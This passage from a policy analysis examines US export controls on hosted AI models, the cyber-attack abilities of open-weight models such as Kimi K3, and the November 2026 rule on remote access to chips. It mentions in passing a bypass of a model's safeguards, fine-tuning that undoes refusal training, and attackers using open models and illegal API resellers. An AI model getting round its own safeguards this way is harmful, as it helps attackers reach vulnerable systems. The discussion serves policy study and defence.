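Mayer Brown and Rozenshtein both treat the bill as a sign that the Bureau lacks this power now. That inference is reasonable but not conclusive, because legislators sometimes pass a bill to remove doubt about a power that an agency may already have. The Bureau's later behaviour also suggests that it lacks the power, since its November 2026 rule on remote access to chips works by requiring licences for the hardware.

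If the bill passed, it would support an order like the one in June much better than current law does. The definition depends on where the user and the server are, so it would cover a foreign national in Ohio who used a server in Virginia, as well as a user in Toronto. But the bill was not written for the special difficulty of general-purpose models, and it does not make clear whether one dangerous use of a model would let the Secretary restrict all its other uses. The Secretary would have to tell congressional committees about planned regulations and the risks they address, but a private letter to one company might not count as a regulation.

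### Which failures came from generality

Comparing general models with a narrower product helps separate the effects of generality from those of bad process. A hosted tool made only for penetration testing would have had far fewer customers, most of them security companies that its maker knew by name. If the government had sent the same letter about that tool, suspending it would have hurt those companies, but legal-software developers and hospitals would have lost nothing. The maker could probably have sorted its customers by nationality within days.

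The argument over whether access is an export would have been the same if every model were narrow, because it arises from hosting, and the cloud-computing opinions apply to specialised software too. Generality matters more to the theory about outputs. Under that theory, the maker of a general model would have to pick out a few controlled answers from millions of ordinary ones, whereas nearly everything a penetration-testing tool produces concerns security.

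| Problem in June 2026 | Main cause | Could a better order have fixed it? |
|---|---|---|
| People with no interest in hacking lost the model | Generality | Partly, by restricting only some uses |
| Americans lost access | A huge user base and no time to sort it | Largely, with notice and a simpler test than nationality |
| Allied governments lost access | An overbroad order | Yes, by naming countries or users of concern |
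| Other developers could not tell what would bring them a letter | Secrecy | Yes, by publishing criteria |
| People suspected a political motive | Politics and secrecy | Partly, by testing rival models in the same way |
| The Bureau's authority over hosted use was doubtful | A statute written for transfers | No |

The worldwide shutdown was only partly due to the model's generality. Only a product with very broad appeal acquires hundreds of millions of users, and checking all their passports would be slow and intrusive even with a year's notice. But Anthropic objected specifically that it could not exclude foreigners at short notice. Blocking particular countries or suspending particular accounts would have been easier.

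Whether the haste was justified depends on whose account is right. If a usable cyber weapon was available to the public and Anthropic had refused to act, waiting weeks for consultation would have been reckless. If the bypass was minor, a few days of joint testing would have done little harm. In either case, the government could have acted quickly and then published its reasons, as Rasser's proposed agency would have to do.

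Politics is the hardest cause to assess. The administration was already in a dispute with Anthropic, which the Pentagon had labelled a supply-chain risk in February. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth celebrated the June order and said it vindicated the February label. Rozenshtein adds that the government reportedly had no plans to restrict other models with comparable cyber abilities.

The courts have since disagreed about the Pentagon's decision. A California judge ruled that it was retaliation for Anthropic's public criticism (Law360, *Anthropic Judge Rejects Trump's Nat'l Security 'Blank Check'*). A divided appeals panel in Washington then held that the Pentagon was justified in citing national security (Law360, *DC Circ. Denies Anthropic's Security Risk Suit Against DOD*). Anthropic has asked that court to reconsider.

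None of this proves that the Commerce Department acted for political reasons. The government also asked OpenAI to limit the launch of GPT-5.6 that month, which suggests that its concern about cyber abilities extended beyond one company. But OpenAI received a request rather than a legal order, and without published test results, outsiders can't tell whether the different treatment was justified.

### What a better-drafted order could have done

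The government could have described the danger instead of naming two products. Mayer Brown suggests using 0Y521, the temporary class in which the Bureau once put software for analysing satellite images. Once officials had worked out the technical parameters of the models that worried them, they could publish those parameters as an entry in that class, and every developer could check its own models against them. The entry might specify, for example, how often a model produces working exploits in a standard test.

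Such an entry would be much harder to write than the one for satellite-image software, which had four features that an engineer could check. A model's score for writing exploits depends on the test, the number of attempts and the safeguards in place. The government's own cyber benchmark is classified, so the Bureau would have to publish some version of it or ask companies to comply with a standard they could not see.

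The order could also have been narrower from the start. If officials were worried about a partner with links to China, an ordinary "is informed" letter could have required a licence for that partner alone. The military-intelligence regulation would have supported restrictions on users in the countries it names. Anthropic's foreign employees could have kept their access to work on the safeguards, as they did after June 26.

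Restricting only the dangerous uses would have been less reliable. Fable already passed suspicious requests to an older model, but the bypass had defeated some of its safeguards. The government might have required a cruder measure, such as sending all programming requests to the older model until Anthropic had repaired the fault. Programmers would have had worse service, but Legion could probably have continued its contract reviews. An attacker might still have disguised a request for an exploit as something else.

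A good order would also have set an expiry date and stated what Anthropic had to do to have the restriction lifted. The June letters led to commitments, but the company and its customers had to wait for private negotiations to learn what they would be. Even a well-drafted order could not have given the Bureau clear authority over foreigners' use of a hosted model. That authority probably has to come from Congress.

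## Downloadable models and the alternative of controlling chips

Even if Congress gave the Bureau clear authority over hosted models, restricting one model might achieve little when people can download another. On June 13, 2026, the day after the US order on Fable 5 and Mythos 5, the Chinese company Z.ai released GLM-5.2, the open-weight model that Hugging Face used in July to investigate its break-in. Graylin and Rosenwasser (2026), in *Will the New Export Controls Shake the Foundations of the U.S. AI Industry?*, call the release the market's reply. Z.ai may have chosen the date in response to the order, but it must have started training the model long before.

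A government that cannot restrict the models could restrict the chips that developers train them on. Chips also have many uses, but they are physical objects that officials can count.

### Why publishing a model takes it outside export law

US export rules generally do not cover published software, meaning software that the public can get and pass on without restriction. Posting a file on an open website is enough. The Wassenaar and EU lists have a similar exemption. It protects free speech and scientific exchange, and it spares officials from licensing something that everyone already has. (Some encryption software stays under special rules even after publication.)

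Under the exemption, a company that publishes its model weights usually needs no licence, even though one that keeps them secret may receive a letter requiring a licence for every foreign user. The rescinded 2025 control on model weights also excluded open-weight models. Catch-all controls do not fill this gap, because they mostly apply to items under US jurisdiction, which excludes published software. An American who knowingly helped a foreign weapons programme use a published model could still break the law, but the law would be restricting the help rather than the model.

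Congress could narrow the exemption for future American models, but it could not recall existing copies and has little power over the leading open-weight models, most of which come from Chinese companies.

A developer that publishes a model's weights permanently loses most of its means of preventing misuse, according to *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber*, a July 2026 study by the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI). The developer can no longer monitor for misuse, improve safeguards after someone bypasses them, choose who uses the model, or withdraw it. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (Gomes, 2026) cites earlier AISI work in which a few dozen training examples undid a model's refusal training within minutes.

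Legitimate users value some of the same properties, because they can keep their data on their own machines and no provider can change or discontinue the model they depend on. This looked more important after the June order cut off allied governments. *Sovereign by necessity?* recommends open-weight models as one of several hedges for countries without a frontier developer of their own.

### How far behind the open models are

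In July 2026, AISI and its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), measured the gap using Kimi K3, a model from the Beijing company Moonshot AI. They published the results in *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026). Moonshot launched Kimi K3 as a hosted model on July 16 and later published the weights under its own licence (TechInformed, *Open weight AI model Kimi K3 completes simulated network attack*).

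In one test, ExploitBench, the model received 41 known flaws in V8, the part of the Chrome browser that runs JavaScript, and was scored on how far it got with each, from crashing the program to running arbitrary code on the target. Kimi K3 scored 32 per cent, compared with 24 per cent for GLM-5.2, the best open-weight model in June. The testers also used the 32-step simulated company network that Mythos Preview had captured in three of ten attempts that spring. GLM-5.2 reached step 11 on average.

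| Test | Kimi K3 | Leading closed models |
|---|---|---|
| Flaws exploited to the point of running any code | 0 of 41 | 20 of 41 on average |
| Average step reached on the simulated network | 17 of 32 | 28.5 of 32 |
| Attempts that captured the whole network | 1 of 10 | 6 of 10 and 7 of 10 for the two best |

Kimi K3 was clearly behind, but it could sometimes take over a small, weakly defended network by itself. The assessment was preliminary. Moonshot's hosting arrangements limited which tests the two institutes could run, and their estimate of the model's overall cyber ability is based only on ExploitBench.

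The institutes also switched off the closed models' outer safeguards to measure the most those models could do. An attacker who has not passed a provider's checks gets the public version, which blocks many such requests. Kimi K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting any of the attacks, so the practical gap for an attacker without that clearance was probably smaller than the table suggests.

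Irregular's *Assessing Kimi K3 Against Offensive Security Benchmarks* found a similar pattern on a set of long cyber tasks. Every publicly tested model had scored zero on these tasks at the end of 2025. Closed models began to solve some of them in early 2026, and Kimi K3 did so within months. But the best closed models were still much more reliable on the hardest tests, which require a model to sustain a long operation and recover from setbacks.

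Researchers often measure the gap as the time open-weight models take to match an earlier closed model. AISI's July study put it at 4 to 7 months for cyber abilities, down from 6 to 10 months through most of 2025. Epoch AI uses a different index, and Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* gives the gap for a later Z.ai model, GLM-5.3.

The newest result is AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (December 2026). Moonshot released Kimi K3.1 Pro in October and published its weights in November. Kimi performed about as well as Mythos 5 on three new simulated networks with stronger security than the older one, though neither model completed the hardest. AISI thinks the gap has broadly held while both kinds of model have improved. *Open-Weight Kimi K3.1 Pro Matches Claude Mythos 5 in UK Cyber Tests* (Faisal, 2026) reports that one of the networks had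 antivirus software on every machine, Kimi refused no tasks, and a successful run cost about $42.

Moonshot says it cut hacking data before releasing this model's weights, to make the model less dangerous (Constantin, 2026, *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*). The model might have been better at hacking without the cut, but it still at least matched the level Mythos 5 had reached in June. That fits the view that hacking is hard to separate from programming.

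### Time for defenders or a burden on the compliant

People draw opposite conclusions from a gap of a few months between the best closed models and downloadable ones. AISI sees it as time to prepare, when defenders with access to the best closed models can act before attackers get similar abilities without safeguards. Helen Toner, who rejects strict nonproliferation, calls such a period an "adaptation buffer".

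AISI's reasoning supplies the best argument for export controls, though AISI was not defending them. If defenders can use the strongest models and attackers cannot, defenders have several months to find and patch the flaws that those models find easily. When a weaker open-weight model is then released, fewer of those flaws are left for attackers to find with it. Graylin and Rosenwasser, who oppose the June order, accept that a model like Mythos could give a hostile user a real advantage against fragile financial and infrastructure systems if its safeguards failed.

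The June order allows a rough test of this argument. AISI found that GLM-5.2 matched closed models from the previous November and February, so it was not a substitute for Mythos 5 as a hacking tool. Kimi K3.1 Pro was much closer to one. If the order had stayed in force, it could have denied attackers that level of ability for about five months, until Moonshot published Kimi's weights in November.

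Five months is long enough to repair a lot of software. But the original order also stopped hospitals, security researchers and allied governments from using the models, which were their best tool for making repairs. A delay is much more useful if verified defenders keep their access, as some did after June 26.

Graylin and Rosenwasser think such orders mainly hurt the companies that obey them. They argue that when Washington shows it can cut off access overnight, foreign customers move from American models to ones it cannot switch off. As evidence, they cite OpenRouter, a service that lets developers send requests to many companies' models. Chinese open-weight models had less than 2 per cent of its traffic in late 2024 and about 61 per cent of usage among the top models in 2026.

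OpenRouter attracts developers who find it easy to switch, and its figures leave out large customers who buy directly from Anthropic or OpenAI. Most of the rise must have come before the June order, since Graylin and Rosenwasser published these numbers less than three weeks after it. Price seems to explain more of the rise than the order does. The House Homeland Security Committee (2026), whose report treats Chinese models as a security risk, says they have spread in the American economy because they cost little, are easy to customise and perform close to the frontier. It also says much of this use is hard to track.

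Gomes argues more broadly that restricting access without offering a supervised alternative moves risk elsewhere, because users turn to unapproved tools, foreign cloud services or downloaded models that nobody monitors. Gomes cites a Gartner survey in which 69 per cent of organisations knew or suspected that their employees were using prohibited AI tools. But how employees get around workplace rules is a poor guide to how attackers behave. For ordinary users, Gomes proposes subsidised, monitored cloud access, which would keep more of them where a provider can notice misuse.

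General-purpose models make this dispute harder to resolve because how easily another model can replace them depends on the task. A customer who wants contracts reviewed can often switch models the same day, so an American provider may lose the sale. An attacker who needs a working exploit may have to wait months for an open model that is equally good at writing one. Most of a control's commercial cost therefore comes at the start, while its security benefit lasts only until open models catch up at the dangerous task.

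Attackers were already using open models by autumn 2026. *Familiar weaknesses, exploited faster* (November 2026), from Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, described a wave of attacks since September by people using AI agents. According to *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks* (Martin, 2026), these attackers run hacking frameworks built for authorised testing, together with "cheap, capable open models or illegal API resellers". The resellers sell access to models that providers host. Some attackers apparently still wanted those models, so better customer checks would probably have some effect.

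The NCSC also said that none of the weaknesses the attackers exploited were new. Organisations could have fixed them without any special AI model but hadn't, which suggests that they use extra time poorly. A five-month delay doesn't help a company that leaves known flaws unpatched for a year.

### Why chips are easier to control

The chips that train language models are as general as the models, in the sense that they can also forecast the weather, search for new drugs or choose the next video in a social media feed. But nobody can copy a chip by sending a file, and large numbers of chips fill whole buildings and use a lot of power. They are also concentrated in a few places. Gomes cites Epoch AI data that put the United States' share of the world's computing performance in large AI clusters at about three quarters and China's at about 15 per cent.

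US rules already required a licence to send advanced chips to a company headquartered in China, even for delivery in another country. The company could still legally rent the same chips from a data centre that somebody else owned. Renting transfers no hardware, so it raised the same legal problem as a foreigner's use of Fable. The Commerce Department says in the Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026) that it wanted to stop companies from using remote computing to get around limits on physical shipments.

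The new rule, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), took effect on November 19. Exporters need a licence to send advanced chips to any data centre in the world if they know it will supply significant computing power to a company headquartered in Macau or a country under a US arms embargo, such as China. The same applies if the company's parent is headquartered in one of those places. Officials consider each application individually.

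The duty continues after the sale. A data centre that later takes on such customers must get a licence then. One that already had them must get a licence within 90 days, by February 17, 2027, or risk losing future supplies. According to the law firm Morrison Foerster, the chips remain controlled even when they are built into a foreign product.

The rule also requires a licence to send advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, because the Bureau thinks buyers there are more likely than usual to divert them. Companies with American headquarters or parents are exempt if the exporter reports the transactions. The Bureau threatens countries that tolerate evasion with penalties including import restrictions and tighter licensing.

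### How much computing power is "significant"

Morrison Foerster gives the threshold as 12 million units of total processing performance. A chip's score is the number of operations it can do per second, in trillions, multiplied by the length in bits of the numbers it works on. Nvidia's H100, a widely used AI chip, does about 990 trillion operations a second on 16-bit numbers:

990 × 16 ≈ 15,800

12,000,000 ÷ 15,800 ≈ 760 chips

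A data centre can therefore rent out just under 760 H100s to Chinese companies without reaching the threshold. Several data centres count as one if their owner links them to share work. The table shows roughly how long 760 H100s would take to train models of different sizes, assuming they run at 40 per cent of their theoretical speed.

| Training operations | Example | Time on 760 H100s |
|---|---|---|
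| 5 × 10^23 | The imaginary biological sequence model described earlier | About 3 weeks |
| 10^25 | The EU's threshold for systemic risk | About 1 year |
| 10^26 | California's threshold for a frontier model | About 10 years |

The threshold is well suited to slowing the largest training runs. It still allows developers to train a narrow biological tool or fine-tune almost any model. A company willing to take longer could also train a fairly large general-purpose model, particularly if it rents chips from several unconnected data centres.

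### The exemption for recommender systems

The data-centre licence does not apply to commercial recommender systems, the software that online shops use to suggest products and social media companies use to choose posts. The Bureau exempts them because, in its view, they do not pose the same threat to national security. The exemption spares a lot of ordinary business. Without it, an American or Malaysian data centre might lose Chinese online shops as customers for no clear gain in security.

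But the exemption makes a rule about a physical input partly a purpose-based control, which controls on chips were supposed to avoid. Officials can count 5,000 chips and find out who rents them. To decide whether the data centre needs a licence, they now also have to know what the customer is doing with the chips.

The same chips can run a recommender system or train a language model, so the hardware doesn't show which one a customer is doing. Nor does the customer's line of business, since a large social media company may do both. It could run recommendations during the day, when most people are online, and train a language model at night. Data centres must carry out due diligence on customers, including who owns them, but ownership records do not show what software is running.

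A data centre could monitor how its chips behave, which would catch some crude violations. Training a large language model usually keeps thousands of chips busy together for weeks, with heavy traffic between them, while answering shoppers' requests produces many short jobs that rise and fall with the time of day. Monitoring would work less well when the chips are used to train a recommender, which can look much like training a language model, especially as many newer recommenders also use transformers.

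Inspectors could learn more by examining the customer's code, records and finished models. Customers would object that these contain trade secrets and personal data, and a data centre in Singapore may have no right to see them. A more practical rule would require customers to run exempt work on separate machines, keep logs, and accept occasional audits by an outsider who reports only whether the work qualifies for the exemption.

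Controlling chips restores one useful part of the Chemical Weapons Convention's test, because an inspector can ask whether the quantity of chips fits the stated purpose. A small online shop that rented 5,000 H100s would have to explain why it needed them. The test is much weaker for a video platform with hundreds of millions of users, which could plausibly need that many and is also the kind of company most able to train a frontier model.

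### Smuggling and shifting rules

Physical goods are easier to trace than files, but people still smuggle them. In December 2025, the US Justice Department said it had broken up a network that smuggled at least $160 million worth of Nvidia H100 and H200 chips between October 2024 and May 2025. According to Gomes, the smugglers falsified shipping papers to hide where the chips were going. At an assumed price of $30,000 per chip, $160 million would buy about 5,300 chips, or seven times the new threshold for a data centre.

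The case shows that investigators can trace chips through paperwork, payments and warehouses, which they can't do with a downloaded model. One case isn't enough to estimate how much smuggling they miss. The network had also operated for seven months, long enough for a buyer to start using the first chips delivered.

Renting is harder to police than smuggling because the chips may be exactly where the exporter said they would be. According to Reuters' *How Nvidia's Jensen Huang got entangled in a China chip and spy scandal* (2026), the New York Times reported in October 2025 on a federal investigation into Megaspeed, a cloud-computing company, and possible exports of advanced chips to China. The investigation does not establish that Megaspeed broke the law. This grew into a wider controversy about Nvidia's business in China, and Dille (2026), in *Commerce Department moves to close AI chip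 loophole*, describes the November rule as the first policy response to it. Betz (2026), in *The Jensen Huang and Nvidia controversy*, reports that Nvidia's chief executive faces questions in Congress about export controls, among other matters.

The government has also changed its mind about which chips to withhold. In the same month that the Justice Department announced the smuggling case, President Trump said the United States would allow Nvidia to ship H200s to China. People had been smuggling these chips in the spring. Graylin and Rosenwasser report that Beijing then discouraged its AI companies from buying them, to create demand for Chinese chips.

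These reversals make it hard to judge how well chip controls work. Graylin and Rosenwasser call the controls a cautionary tale, because Chinese developers closed much of the gap during three years of tightening restrictions. The gap did narrow, but nobody can observe how small it would have been without the controls. Smuggling, rented chips and better algorithms could all have helped Chinese developers catch up despite the restrictions.

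### What chip controls cannot reach

Controls on chips come too late for models that developers have already trained, because running a model takes far less hardware than training it. Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion weights, so even at four bits each it takes up 1.4 terabytes, which is too much for a home computer but would fit in the memory of about ten H200s. An attacker could rent those from an ordinary cloud company and stay far below a threshold of 760 chips. Smaller models run on a laptop, as Gomes points out, where no cloud provider can see what they are used for.

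Chip controls may still limit how many copies somebody can run. A government running thousands of agents to search for flaws, or a company serving millions of customers, would need a lot of hardware. The November rule applies to running models as well as training them, so it could restrict both. It does little about a criminal group that needs one copy for a weekend. AISI estimated in July that a long attempt on its simulated network cost $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek's V4-Pro, though V4-Pro didn't get as far.

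More efficient training weakens chip controls in the same way it weakens compute thresholds. If better methods achieve a given ability with a third of the computation, 760 chips can do what once took 2,280. The Bureau could lower the threshold, but it would then have to license many more data centres, and most of their customers would have nothing to do with frontier AI.

Developers can also save computing power by distilling someone else's model. They still need chips, but they avoid much of the research and trial and error that the original developer paid for. The House Homeland Security Committee finds that much of China's apparent progress depends on abilities extracted from American models. If the Committee is right, limits on heavy or coordinated use of hosted models would protect the American lead in a way that chip controls cannot.

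Gomes would build the control into the chips, which could prove what kind of work they had done or block unauthorised work. They could help inspectors verify the recommender exemption, because a data centre could provide a trustworthy record without handing over the customer's code. Gomes acknowledges difficulties with older hardware, with running such a system at scale and with civil liberties. Millions of chips without these features are already in use, and their owners have no obvious reason to replace them early.
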